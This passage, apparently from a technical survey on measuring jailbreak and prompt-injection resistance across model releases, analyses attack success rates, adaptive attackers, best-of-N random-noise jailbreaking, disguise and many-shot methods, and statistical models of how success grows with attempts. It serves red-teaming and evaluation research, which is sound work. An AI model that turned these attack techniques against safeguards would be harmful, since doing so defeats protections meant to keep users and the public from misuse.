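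The results also vary a great deal by subject. Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models failed on few or none. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. A developer can evidently improve a model in one area while it gets worse in another, so an overall ASR depends on how many requests of each kind the tester included.

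### Attempts and requests in the HackAgent study

Franco divides successes by attempts, not by requests. This affects the success rate only when the study pools tree search and persuasion, because each method alone counts one attempt per request. In the pooled rate, each request counts twice, so a request on which one method succeeds and the other fails scores 50%, even though a real attacker who tried both would have succeeded.

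If tree search breaks a share $t$ of the requests and persuasion breaks a share $p$, then the share $u$ broken by at least one of them satisfies

$$\max(t,p)\;\le\;u\;\le\;t+p$$

For Fable 5 this gives between 5.0% and 5.4% of requests, compared with a pooled ASR of 2.72%. The range is 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% to 16.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 is still clearly the most resistant of the three in these tests. The ranges for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 overlap, so either could be the more resistant of the two. Their order also depends on how many of the five judges must confirm a jailbreak. Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1 if only one or two must confirm it.

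The static disguises come in six types, so each request received six attempts. The 80 successes against Opus 4.8 are 0.17% of attempts. Even if each success involved a different request, they would cover only 1.0% of requests.

The amount of work in an "attempt" also varies by method. A persuasion attempt is one prompt, while a tree search with Franco's settings (three levels, three new branches from each prompt, at most four prompts kept) could send around two dozen if it starts from a single root. This matters more for comparing the two methods than for comparing models under the same method.

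### Anthropic's adaptive tests

Anthropic has published results from adaptive attackers for several model releases. The tests cover prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but they show how a developer might repeat an adaptive test over time. The attacker is Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers.

In the computer-use test, the agent works through a graphical interface. The table combines figures that VentureBeat took from the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 with figures from Anthropic's September card. All the models were tested with extended thinking, in which they reason at length before acting, and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

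| Model | Success in a single attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 (42.9%) |
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14.3%) |

The 78.6% figure matches 11 of 14 scenarios, so the February test may well have had 14 scenarios too. The improvement since then looks substantial. The order of the last two models means very little, because Fable 5.1 failed twice in 2,800 attempts and Opus 5 failed five times. Turning off extended thinking matters more than the choice between them, since it raises Opus 5's failure rate to 3.57%, with 4 of 14 scenarios broken.

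The number of attempts mattered just as much for the previous Opus model, Opus 4.5. On the older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers had a 4.7% chance of success with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder. That benchmark used a different set of attacks, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

The coding results are much harder to compare across releases. In February, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker had broken all 40 scenarios against Opus 5. Because the attacker had improved and other test conditions may also have changed, these results don't show that Opus became easier to attack.

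Fable 5 has two very different scores. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the June system card that adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. The September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5, even with the weaker of its two attackers. Fallback explains part of the difference, since Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 in the September test. But 9.70% is more than four times Opus 4.8's June score, so the attacker, the scenarios or the settings must have changed as well. How much each contributed can't be determined from the published figures.

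The comparison within the September card is better controlled because Gray Swan ran both of its attackers on every model. With the first attacker, the rates were 9.70% for Fable 5 and 9.26% for Fable 5.1. With the stronger one, they were 86.87% and 56.87%. A tester with only the first attacker would have found no meaningful difference between the two releases.

Anthropic attributes almost all of that 30-point difference to the fallback to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered every request that led to a successful attack, while Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself. However, the classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, and it may have passed the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8, leaving Fable 5.1 with only the easier ones. To measure the model's own resistance, Gray Swan would have to switch the classifier off, and Anthropic no longer allows outside evaluators to do that.

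Shade is also not fully adapted to the newest model. It can refine its attacks during a test, but it did its long-term learning on earlier Claude models. New models therefore keep some of the advantage they have in a replay test. To make the test equal, testers would need to train a new attacker against each model, giving each attacker the same starting point and amount of training.

### A comparison with four cells

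Testers can learn more by combining adaptation with replay than by using either alone. The same attacker gets one budget to develop attacks on the old model and an equal budget to start over on the new one. For every harmful request, the tester saves the best prompt from each search, even if that prompt failed. The tester then sends both sets of prompts to both models.

The final scores should come from new responses, generated after the search for attacks ends. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, and a search tends to keep prompts that succeeded by luck. Counting the responses from the search would therefore overstate how well each set of attacks works on the model it was developed against.

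Suppose that three different pairs of models produce the following success rates. The numbers are invented.

| Pair of models | Old-model attacks, on old | Old-model attacks, on new | New-model attacks, on old | New-model attacks, on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hardening | 60% | 10% | 50% | 15% |
| Patching | 60% | 10% | 12% | 58% |
| Some of each | 60% | 10% | 30% | 35% |

A replay test measures only the first two numbers, which are the same in every row, so the tester would report a fall from 60% to 10% each time.

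The equal-effort comparison is between the first and last numbers. With general hardening, an attacker who starts over has a 15% success rate on the new model, compared with 60% on the old one. Attacks developed on the new model also succeed 50% of the time on the old one, because a prompt that nearly works on the new model often works on the old one.

With patching, the attacker has a 58% success rate on the new model, so it is hardly more resistant than the old one. The new attacks succeed only 12% of the time on the old model. The two models have different weaknesses, so each looks strong against attacks made for the other. The same numbers could arise if the developer had patched nothing and the new model's training had happened to replace one set of weaknesses with another. The distinction matters for explaining the change, but in both cases an attacker with the same budget gets about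 the same result on the new model as on the old one.

Real pairs of models will probably look more like the last row. In that row, the ASR at equal effort falls from 60% to 35%, a 25-point improvement, which is half of what the replay test suggests.

A fair comparison also requires the attacker to start with equal knowledge of both models. People have usually had months to find and publish jailbreaks for the old model. If the attacker uses these against the old model and has none for the new one, the new model will look more resistant simply because it is new. One solution is to start both searches without any known jailbreaks. Another is to give the attacker the same public collection of jailbreaks for both models, which is more realistic but favours the new model if its developer has patched it against them.

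The budget also has to suit the models. When an attacker breaks every scenario on two models, as Gray Swan's did with all 40 on Fable 5 and Opus 5, the share of scenarios broken doesn't show which model is more resistant. The tester should then reduce the number of attempts until the share can distinguish them. If the attacker breaks nothing on either model, the tester needs a larger budget or a better attacker.

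None of the tests so far fills all four cells. OpenAI took attacks aimed at older GPT models and replayed them on both old and new ones, which roughly fills the first two cells. Franco attacked each model directly, which fills the first and last cells, but used different attackers for the two Fable models. Because HackAgent logs every attempt, Franco could fill much of the remaining two cells by replaying the saved prompts.

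### Whether adaptive attacks can be standardised

Unlike a replayed list, an adaptive attack can vary from one test to the next, which is a problem for comparing models. Its success depends on the attacker's skill, the feedback and some luck. Fable 5's two scores on adaptive coding tests show how serious the problem can be, as does Franco's change of attacker. Nasr and colleagues warn that their success rates are not necessarily comparable from one defence to another.

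Testers can, however, fix the procedure and let the prompts change. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do this for agents that browse the web in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their attacker is a language model that rewrites a malicious pop-up in response to the defence. It gets at most 10 rounds for each page and can't carry anything it learns to another page or defence. The procedure also fixes which parts of the page the attacker may change, what it knows about the defence and what counts as success. Attacks on agents that rely on screenshots succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across 10 defence configurations. For agents that also read the page's underlying code, the average was 91.99% across 11 configurations.

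Zhang and colleagues also replay finished attack pages on other agents without changing them. Their benchmark compares defences rather than successive releases, but a developer could use the same two steps to fill all four cells.

A standard procedure still needs a particular attacker, and attackers improve. A developer who switches to a better attacker should also run it on the previous model, as Gray Swan did in September, and keep running the old attacker for a while so that the two series overlap. Repeating the whole search several times on each model also helps, since one lucky discovery can change the result, but it is expensive. Franco abandoned the iterative refinement attack on Fable 5.1 because the first attempt used up the available credit.

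A developer can train against a standard attacker just as it can train against a standard list of attacks, so standardisation brings back one weakness of replay tests. Training against an attacker that keeps adapting is more likely to produce general robustness, but the model may still learn that attacker's usual methods. Nasr and colleagues say that developers should not treat their automated attacks as a target, and also recommend human testing. It would be sensible to compare releases with a standard attacker and to let other attackers, including people, try whatever they like. If these other attackers easily break a successor that did well against the standard one, the developer should not claim that the successor is harder to jailbreak in general.

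## Experiments with repeated random attempts

Best-of-N requires almost no skill from the attacker, so it is easier to standardise than adaptive attacks, which depend heavily on skill. A program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as switching capital letters and scrambling the spelling, and sends the result to the target model. If the response is harmless, the program makes new random changes to the original request and tries again, for up to N attempts in total. The attack counts as successful if any attempt produces a harmful response.

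This makes best-of-N convenient for comparing releases. The program doesn't adapt its prompts to the responses, so it treats the predecessor and the successor alike, and nobody has chosen the prompts because they worked on an older model. The attempts are also independent, so one long run shows roughly what a shorter run would have achieved. A tester can plot each model's ASR against the number of attempts, which gives a budget curve, and compare the two models at any point along their curves.

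### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) introduced the method and tested it on the leading models of that year. The researchers allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the responses. The researchers then read every response it flagged and counted as successful those that gave the user at least some information relevant to the request.

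The manual review matters more as N grows, because a judge's mistakes accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses, then after 1,000 attempts a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have failed on 63% of requests. Some judges are much worse. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reports a blind human check of responses from a small Qwen model, in which only 14% of the successes flagged by one automated judge were harmful.

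Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of 159 requests (0.6%) when Hughes and colleagues sent each request once, unaltered. With best-of-N, the success rate was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000.

| Attempts per request | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.9% | 33.5% | 41.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 41.2% | 49.4% | 11.1% |
| 250 | 75.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 17.9% |
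| 1,000 | 84.8% | 62.7% | 74.4% | 29.6% |
| 10,000 | 92.5% | 78.0% | 88.7% | 49.7% |

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few months after Claude 3 Opus, so the first two columns can serve as a comparison of releases. Sonnet was more resistant at every budget, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 24 at 50 attempts to 14 at 10,000, while the ratio of attempts needed to reach the same success rate grows. Opus reached 58% after 50 attempts, and Sonnet needed between 500 and 1,000, or 10 to 20 times as many. Opus reached 75% after 250 attempts, and Sonnet needed more than 6,000, or at least 24 times as many. A developer could honestly report either trend, but the ratio of attempts is the relevant measure of how much harder an attacker must work.

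These figures are approximate. Hughes and colleagues stopped working on a request at its first apparent success, then estimated the results for smaller budgets by reshuffling the recorded attempts. Reshuffling gives a request partial credit at N attempts if its success came later, but still gives full credit if the success came earlier, so the rates for small N are probably somewhat too high. At large N the rates are too low, because a request counted as unbroken if a person rejected the response the judge had flagged, even if most of its 10,000 attempts were unused. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curve for Claude 3 Opus seems to level off.

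Some requests are harder to jailbreak than others on nearly every model. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each had taken, the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. But the number of attempts for any single request often varied by orders of magnitude between runs. A comparison of releases should therefore use the same requests for both models. If one request takes ten times as many attempts on the successor, that is very little evidence that the successor is more resistant.

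### What the random changes contribute

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so some of these successes might have come from repeating the request. Hughes and colleagues tested this by also sending each request unaltered 500 times. With the same number of attempts, Best-of-N was 3.5 to 22 times as successful on Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also still worked when they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the responses, to zero. This lowered the success rate at 10,000 attempts by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results suggest that most of the benefit usually comes from varying the prompt.

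The successful prompts are unreliable when reused. When Hughes and colleagues sent them again, they produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. The rate was about 30% for text and reached 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't matter to an attacker who wants one answer, because one success is enough. But an attacker with a new request has to start the search over, unless they have a universal jailbreak. A 78% success rate at 10,000 attempts is therefore a much milder failure than a 78% success rate on the first try with a single technique.

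*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measures consistency by counting a request as broken only if all $k$ repeated attempts succeed. If each attempt on a model has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97%, while the chance that all ten succeed is 0.0006%. The at-least-once score falls to zero only if the model never fails. For a misuse test, "at least once" is the right rule, provided that a real attacker could make that many attempts.

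Random variation can also make other methods more efficient. Hughes and colleagues combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Many-shot jailbreaking alone got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 6.3% of requests. The combination reached 74% after 218 attempts, while best-of-N alone needed 6,000, about 28 times as many. This comparison leaves out the much longer prompt used in each attempt and the effort of preparing the examples, which the researchers obtained by running best-of-N on other requests.

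The saving differed for every model, which makes the models harder to rank. After 6,000 attempts with best-of-N alone, Gemini 1.5 Flash looked more resistant than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57.9% of requests broken, compared with 74.2%). With the combined attacks, it looked slightly less resistant (93.7% compared with 89.2%). This isn't a clean comparison, because the method added for Gemini had failed on Claude, so a different one was used there. Still, a modest improvement in the attack can clearly change how a model ranks compared with its rank under random noise alone.

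### Forecasting from a shorter run

Making 10,000 attempts at every request for each new release takes many calls to the target model, so Hughes and colleagues tested whether a shorter run could predict the result of a longer one. They fitted a power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. On this curve, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the shortfall from 100% success by about the same factor. The predictions missed the observed success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio).

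The forecasts worked well for models that ended with low success rates, but were consistently too low for models that ended with high ones. One cause of the underestimates was that they treated any request still unbroken after 1,000 attempts as impossible to break. Such a result is censored, meaning the tester knows only that breaking the request takes more than 1,000 attempts.

Hughes and colleagues also tried giving these requests a small chance of breaking instead. For text, this cut the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 points on GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For images, it made the forecasts too high by 32 points for Sonnet and 26 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The right correction evidently depends on the model's robustness, which is what the tester is trying to measure.

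When a weak model is followed by a strong one, the original method would underestimate the attack success rate against the older model and get the newer model's about right, so the forecast would understate the improvement. If two releases are within a few points of each other, an average error of 4.6 points is too large to tell which is more resistant.

Later work has made short runs more useful for predicting longer ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated how the chance of success varies from request to request. From 100 attempts at each request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000, again a tenfold extension, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Biroli tried a hundredfold extension, from 100 attempts to 10,000, on two small open models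 and found that a fixed power law fitted to the short run gave very inaccurate predictions.

### How soon the first success comes

*Fair ASR* provides a partial check on the 2024 results. It ran best-of-N against GPT-4o with 100 attempts at each of 200 HarmBench requests and succeeded on 54.5% of them. This is reasonably close to the 49.4% that Hughes and colleagues reported, given the different judge and list of requests. Two newer OpenAI models from the open-weight gpt-oss family were less resistant, with success rates of 92% and 71%. They are smaller models and not GPT-4o's successors, but their results show that a later release date doesn't guarantee more resistance.

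*Fair ASR* also measured the average number of calls the attack used per request, counting calls up to the first success and assigning 100 to each request the attack failed to break. Within 100 attempts, the attack had almost the same success rate against Llama 3.1 70B (93%) and the weaker of the two gpt-oss models (92%), but it used an average of 23 calls on the Llama model and 37 on the gpt-oss model.

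In *Depth, Not Breadth* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues looked more closely at how soon attacks succeed. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on four open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. These are mostly a little newer than the models in the original study, but none was near the frontier by 2026.

Unlike Hughes and colleagues, they kept going after the first success, which allows an exact calculation. Suppose that $k_i$ of the $M$ recorded attempts at request $i$ succeeded. For $n$ requests, the expected success rate with $N$ attempts drawn at random from the record is

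$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\binom{M-k_i}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}\right]$$

where the fraction is the chance that all $N$ of them failed. In a random ordering of the attempts, the first success comes on average at attempt $(M+1)/(k_i+1)$. A request with 4 successes in 100 attempts would therefore break at around the 20th.

Zhang and colleagues compared the usual character noise with a fixed disguise that presents the request as a programming task. They sent the disguised prompt 100 times unchanged, so only the model's responses varied. On undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the noise succeeded on 89% of requests within 100 attempts and the disguise on 95%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 92% and 96%. Although these success rates were similar, the disguise needed far fewer attempts. Across the three smaller models, the median number of attempts to the first success was under 2 for the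 disguise and between 11 and 25 for the noise.

The same could happen with two releases. If both fail on about 90% of requests within 100 attempts, one may still take ten times as many attempts to break as the other. However, the median covers only the requests that broke at least once. If a successor became impossible to break on the hardest requests and stayed the same on the rest, its median would fall, and it would look easier to break even though it had improved. Reporting the share of unbroken requests next to the median prevents this misreading.

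### Whether the attempts are really different

While preparing a larger experiment, Zhang and colleagues discovered that some of the earlier results they had treated as best-of-N came from repeating one attempt a hundred times. The programming disguise produces exactly one prompt per request, and they had run the target model at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, so the attempts differed only by small numerical differences in how the servers processed them. Each response was genuine and looked normal, so reading the responses would not have revealed the problem. An audit of 95 sets of stored results found it in several rounds of experiments. Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1 for both attacks and reran the whole set of experiments.

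As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct responses to each request, taking the median over all requests and dividing by N. The result should be close to 1, and it was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main experiments after the repair. A low value suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one, since a safeguard that blocks every attempt with the same stock refusal also produces a low value.

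If a tester ran two releases at different temperatures, one could easily seem much more resistant than the other because of the setting alone. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a published defence that has the model assess a request before answering it, on Llama 3.1 8B against the programming disguise. With the same number of attempts, the attack succeeded on 59 of 100 requests at temperature 1 and on 16 at temperature zero.

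Attempts that pass the check are not all equally useful. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independent variations and adaptive attempts produce different budget curves, and concludes that a budget curve reflects the attack and the judge as well as the model. Two testers who both report ASR@100 may therefore have run quite different tests.

### When random noise is the wrong attack

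Best-of-N is only one attack, and a rather unusual one. A developer can train a model against it, as against any standard attack. The model might then look strong at every N while still having weaknesses that more attempts of the same kind would never find.

The tests of SAGE come close to this case, although the protection there comes from a defence and not from training. With 100 attempts, character noise succeeded on 3% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and none on Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B. A single attempt with the programming disguise succeeded on only 4.7%, 1.8% and 0.2% of requests, respectively, but 100 attempts succeeded on 67%, 22% and 15%. Many of those responses were only mildly harmful, and the figures drop to 24%, 8% and 1% when counting only requests that yielded specific, usable help. Even so, one could hardly have predicted from the flat curve for character noise on the Llama model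 how badly the defence would do against a different attack.

A small change to best-of-N itself can have a similar effect. Hughes and colleagues tested the standard procedure on Cygnet, a hardened model from Gray Swan, and it succeeded on only 5% of requests. When they adjusted the system prompt to suit the attack and left the random part unchanged, the success rate rose to 67%.

Larger surveys of attacks suggest that this unevenness is common. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that the strongest often kept the success rate of fixed-template attacks below 20%, while some adaptive methods exceeded 90% even on advanced models. Grok 4.1 Fast failed 1.5% of the time against one method and 90.5% against another. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found that static disguises almost never worked on either model. Best-of-N with character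 noise might do poorly on these models too, and a poor result would be weak evidence of how they handle a capable attacker.

The kind of random change an attacker uses can decide which system looks safer. Zhang and colleagues protected Llama 3.1 8B with either WildGuard or LlamaGuard 3, classifiers that screen requests before the model sees them. The WildGuard version also cleaned up the text first. With 100 attempts of random character noise, the attacker broke 78% of requests behind WildGuard and 16% behind LlamaGuard. With the same number of attempts at random rewording, the attacker broke 26% behind WildGuard and 52% behind LlamaGuard, which reversed the ranking. A tester comparing releases should therefore run best-of-N with more than one kind of variation, and treat a successor that wins on only one of them as better against only that kind of attack.

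## Mathematical models of how success grows with attempts

For independent random attempts, a budget curve depends only on how easily each request breaks. If one attempt breaks a request with chance $p$, then $N$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For a list of $n$ requests with chances $p_1$ to $p_n$, the expected success rate is the average:

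$$\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

How success grows with attempts depends heavily on how the chance of success per attempt, $p$, varies across requests. Suppose that every request on a list has $p=1\%$. An attacker breaks 63% of them within 100 attempts each and nearly all within 1,000. Now suppose that a tenth of the requests have $p=10\%$ and the rest have $p=0$. The average success rate on a single attempt is still 1%, so a tester who made one attempt per request could not tell the two cases apart. But in the second case the attacker breaks only 10% of the requests within 100 attempts each, and further attempts break no more.

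For a given average chance of success on one attempt, ASR@N is highest when every scenario has the same chance, so extrapolating from the average alone overstates an attacker's success over many attempts. If Gray Swan's first attacker had had the same 2.68% chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 in every coding scenario, 200 independent attempts per scenario would have broken 99.6% of them, but the attacker actually broke about two thirds.

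### The fitted power law and the effort ratio

Nobody knows the individual chances in advance, so Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve directly to their best-of-N success rates:

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR@}N)=aN^{-b}$$

On this curve the success rate at one attempt is $e^{-a}$, so a larger $a$ means the first attempt is less likely to succeed. The exponent $b$ measures how quickly further attempts help the attacker. On logarithmic axes, $-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})$ plotted against $N$ is a straight line with slope $-b$. Hughes and colleagues left the first five data points out of the fit, so $e^{-a}$ is only a rough estimate of the actual success rate at one attempt.

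Solving for $N$ gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate $s$:

$$N(s)=\left(\frac{a}{-\ln s}\right)^{1/b}$$

When two models have the same $b$, the target cancels out of the effort ratio, which is then $(a_{\text{new}}/a_{\text{old}})^{1/b}$ at every success rate.

In this example, the old model has $a=3$ and $b=0.3$, and the new one has $a=6$ and the same $b$, so the effort ratio is $2^{1/0.3}$, or about 10. The last column of the table shows a different new model, with $a=6$ and $b=0.4$. All the numbers are invented.

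| Attempts per request | Old model (a = 3, b = 0.3) | New model (a = 6, b = 0.3) | Other new model (a = 6, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 22% | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 47% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 68% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 83% | 94% |

From the old model to the first new one, the success rate at one attempt falls from 5% to 0.25%, which the developer could announce as a 95% reduction in jailbreaks. At 10,000 attempts it falls from 83% to 68%, and a critic could reply that the new model still fails on two thirds of the requests. Both statements describe the same improvement, since in every row an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts against the new model to get the same result.

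The effort ratio is sensitive to $b$, though. Doubling $a$ multiplies the effort an attacker needs by 10 if $b$ is 0.3, but only by 4 if $b$ is 0.5.

### When the curves cross

The other new model starts just as strong, at 0.25%, but further attempts help the attacker more. Its curve meets the old model's where $3N^{-0.3}=6N^{-0.4}$, which gives $N^{0.1}=2$ and $N=1{,}024$. Beyond 1,024 attempts, the new model is easier to break than the old one.

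The effort ratio for this pair depends on the target success rate. To reach a 5% success rate, the attacker needs 5.7 times as many attempts on the new model as on the old. The ratio falls to 1.7 for a 50% success rate and 0.35 for 90%, where the new model takes fewer attempts than the old. A developer who tests with 10 attempts and an outside researcher who tests with 10,000 would rank the models differently, and each ranking would be correct for the number of attempts used.

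Hughes and colleagues describe the slope as consistent across many models, with most of the variation in $a$. If that held closely, crossings would be rare. But in the fits to their data reported in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), $b$ ranges from 0.26 to 0.49, a wide range given that it enters the effort ratio as $1/b$. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have almost exactly the same $a$ (3.64) but exponents of 0.395 and 0.492. On the fitted curves, GPT-4o takes 2.3 times as many attempts as GPT-4o mini to reach 50%, and 5.9 times as many to reach 90%.

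For the two Claude models in the data, the fits are $a=2.63$, $b=0.448$ for Claude 3 Opus (the table says 3.5 Opus, evidently by mistake) and $a=3.44$, $b=0.312$ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model is more resistant on both parameters, so its advantage grows with the target success rate. The fitted effort ratio is about 11 at a 58% success rate and 20 at 75%, roughly matching the direct measurements. At 90% it is 54, but that figure extrapolates to about 71,000 attempts on Sonnet, and nobody made more than 10,000.

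The success curves of different attacks do cross in real data. Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini with random text changes and with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write text to append to the request. ADV-LLM did better on a single attempt, but the random changes overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

### Why averaging produces a power law

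The power-law fit is surprising because the chance that a model resists all $N$ attempts at any one request is $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially, so it eventually falls much faster than any power of $N$. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that individual requests behave this way in the best-of-N data. The power law appears only in the average over requests.

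After $N$ attempts, the attacker has broken most requests whose per-attempt success probability $p$ is well above $1/N$ and few of those whose $p$ is well below it. The share still unbroken is roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$, so the budget curve shows how many very hard requests the list contains.

In a hypothetical list, half the requests have $p=10\%$, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on. A few dozen attempts at each request break nearly all of the first half. Ten times as many break nearly all of the next quarter, which is half of what remained. Each tenfold increase in attempts halves the unbroken share, which gives a power law with an exponent of $\log_{10}2$, or 0.30. The unbroken share within each group falls exponentially, but the share across the whole list falls more slowly because harder groups remain.

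To state this exactly, let $f(p)$ be the density of the chances over requests. The unbroken share is

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp$$

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if $f(p)$ behaves like $Cp^{\,b-1}$ near zero, the unbroken share approaches $C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b}$ for large $N$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in $N$ requires $f(p)$ to behave this way near zero. When ASR is close to 1, $-\ln(\mathrm{ASR})$ is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so this is the same law that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with $a=C\,\Gamma(b)$.

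The theorem also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success growing faster than any power law. The attack broke every request on that model within the budget, so the list contained no requests hard enough to slow the curve. There is also no power law if all requests have the same $p$, or if none has a $p$ below some minimum.

It is less clear why real lists should have the right density near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to data that show a neat pattern. Either way, $b$ depends partly on the list of requests, so a developer who changes the list between releases could change $b$ without changing the model's resistance.

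### The Beta model

Since the spread of $p$ determines the curve, one can estimate the spread from a short run and calculate the rest. Feng and colleagues assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The average one-attempt success rate is then $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and the unbroken share has an exact formula with a simple approximation:

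$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

So $\alpha$ plays the part of $b$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have chances close to zero and that extra attempts help slowly. (Feng and colleagues at one point describe a small $\alpha$ as meaning rapid growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

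The tester makes $M$ attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The forecast for a larger budget starts from the success rate already measured:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}M)\left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the fitted $\alpha$ was 0.37. A tenfold increase in attempts should then leave 43% of the unbroken requests unbroken, so a success rate of 75% at 100 attempts would become about 89% at 1,000. The actual forecast from 100 attempts was 89.4%, and the measured result was 92.6%. A simpler method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, predicted 77.2%. Like the original best-of-N forecasts, it assumes that requests not yet broken have no chance of being broken later.

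The Beta distribution fit adequately in 9 of the 12 combinations of attack, target and judge that Feng and colleagues tested. The exceptions had borderline results or unusually many requests with chances of success near 0 or 1, which a single two-parameter curve can't easily capture. They tested only two targets, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

The method can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate, which is necessary for calculating an effort ratio. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach 95%. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These estimates are useful, but none of the attacks needed more than about 2.4 times the original 200 attempts.

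Schaeffer and colleagues also recommend fitting the distribution of chances instead of fitting a line to the budget curve. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error in $b$ about tenfold. The two methods agreed less well on the best-of-N data, probably because Hughes and colleagues stopped trying each request after its first success.

### The barrier model and the drifting exponent

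Biroli disputes that there is a fixed exponent to estimate. His model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over an energy barrier. A response starts out safe and becomes harmful only if it crosses the barrier. Part of the barrier depends on the request, and another part is drawn at random for each variation. Raising the temperature makes the random part easier to cross but does not affect the part that depends on the request.

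With one response per variation, this simplifies to a statement about each request's average chance of success. We can write that chance as $p=e^{-E}$, where $E$ is the effective height of the request's barrier. If $E$ follows a normal distribution across requests, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the median request has a chance of $e^{-\mu}$.

A normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives fewer requests with extremely small chances of success than the Beta model does, and their number falls faster further into the tail. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore breaks a larger proportion of the remaining requests than the last one did. The local exponent, measured as the slope of the unbroken share over a short stretch of the curve, should rise slowly with $N$ and never reach a constant value.

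Biroli tested this on small open models using up to 10,000 variations of each of 400 requests. The table shows the local exponent for Qwen2.5 7B under the stricter of two automated judges. The forecast comes from a run with 100 variations.

| Attempts | Measured exponent | Barrier model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
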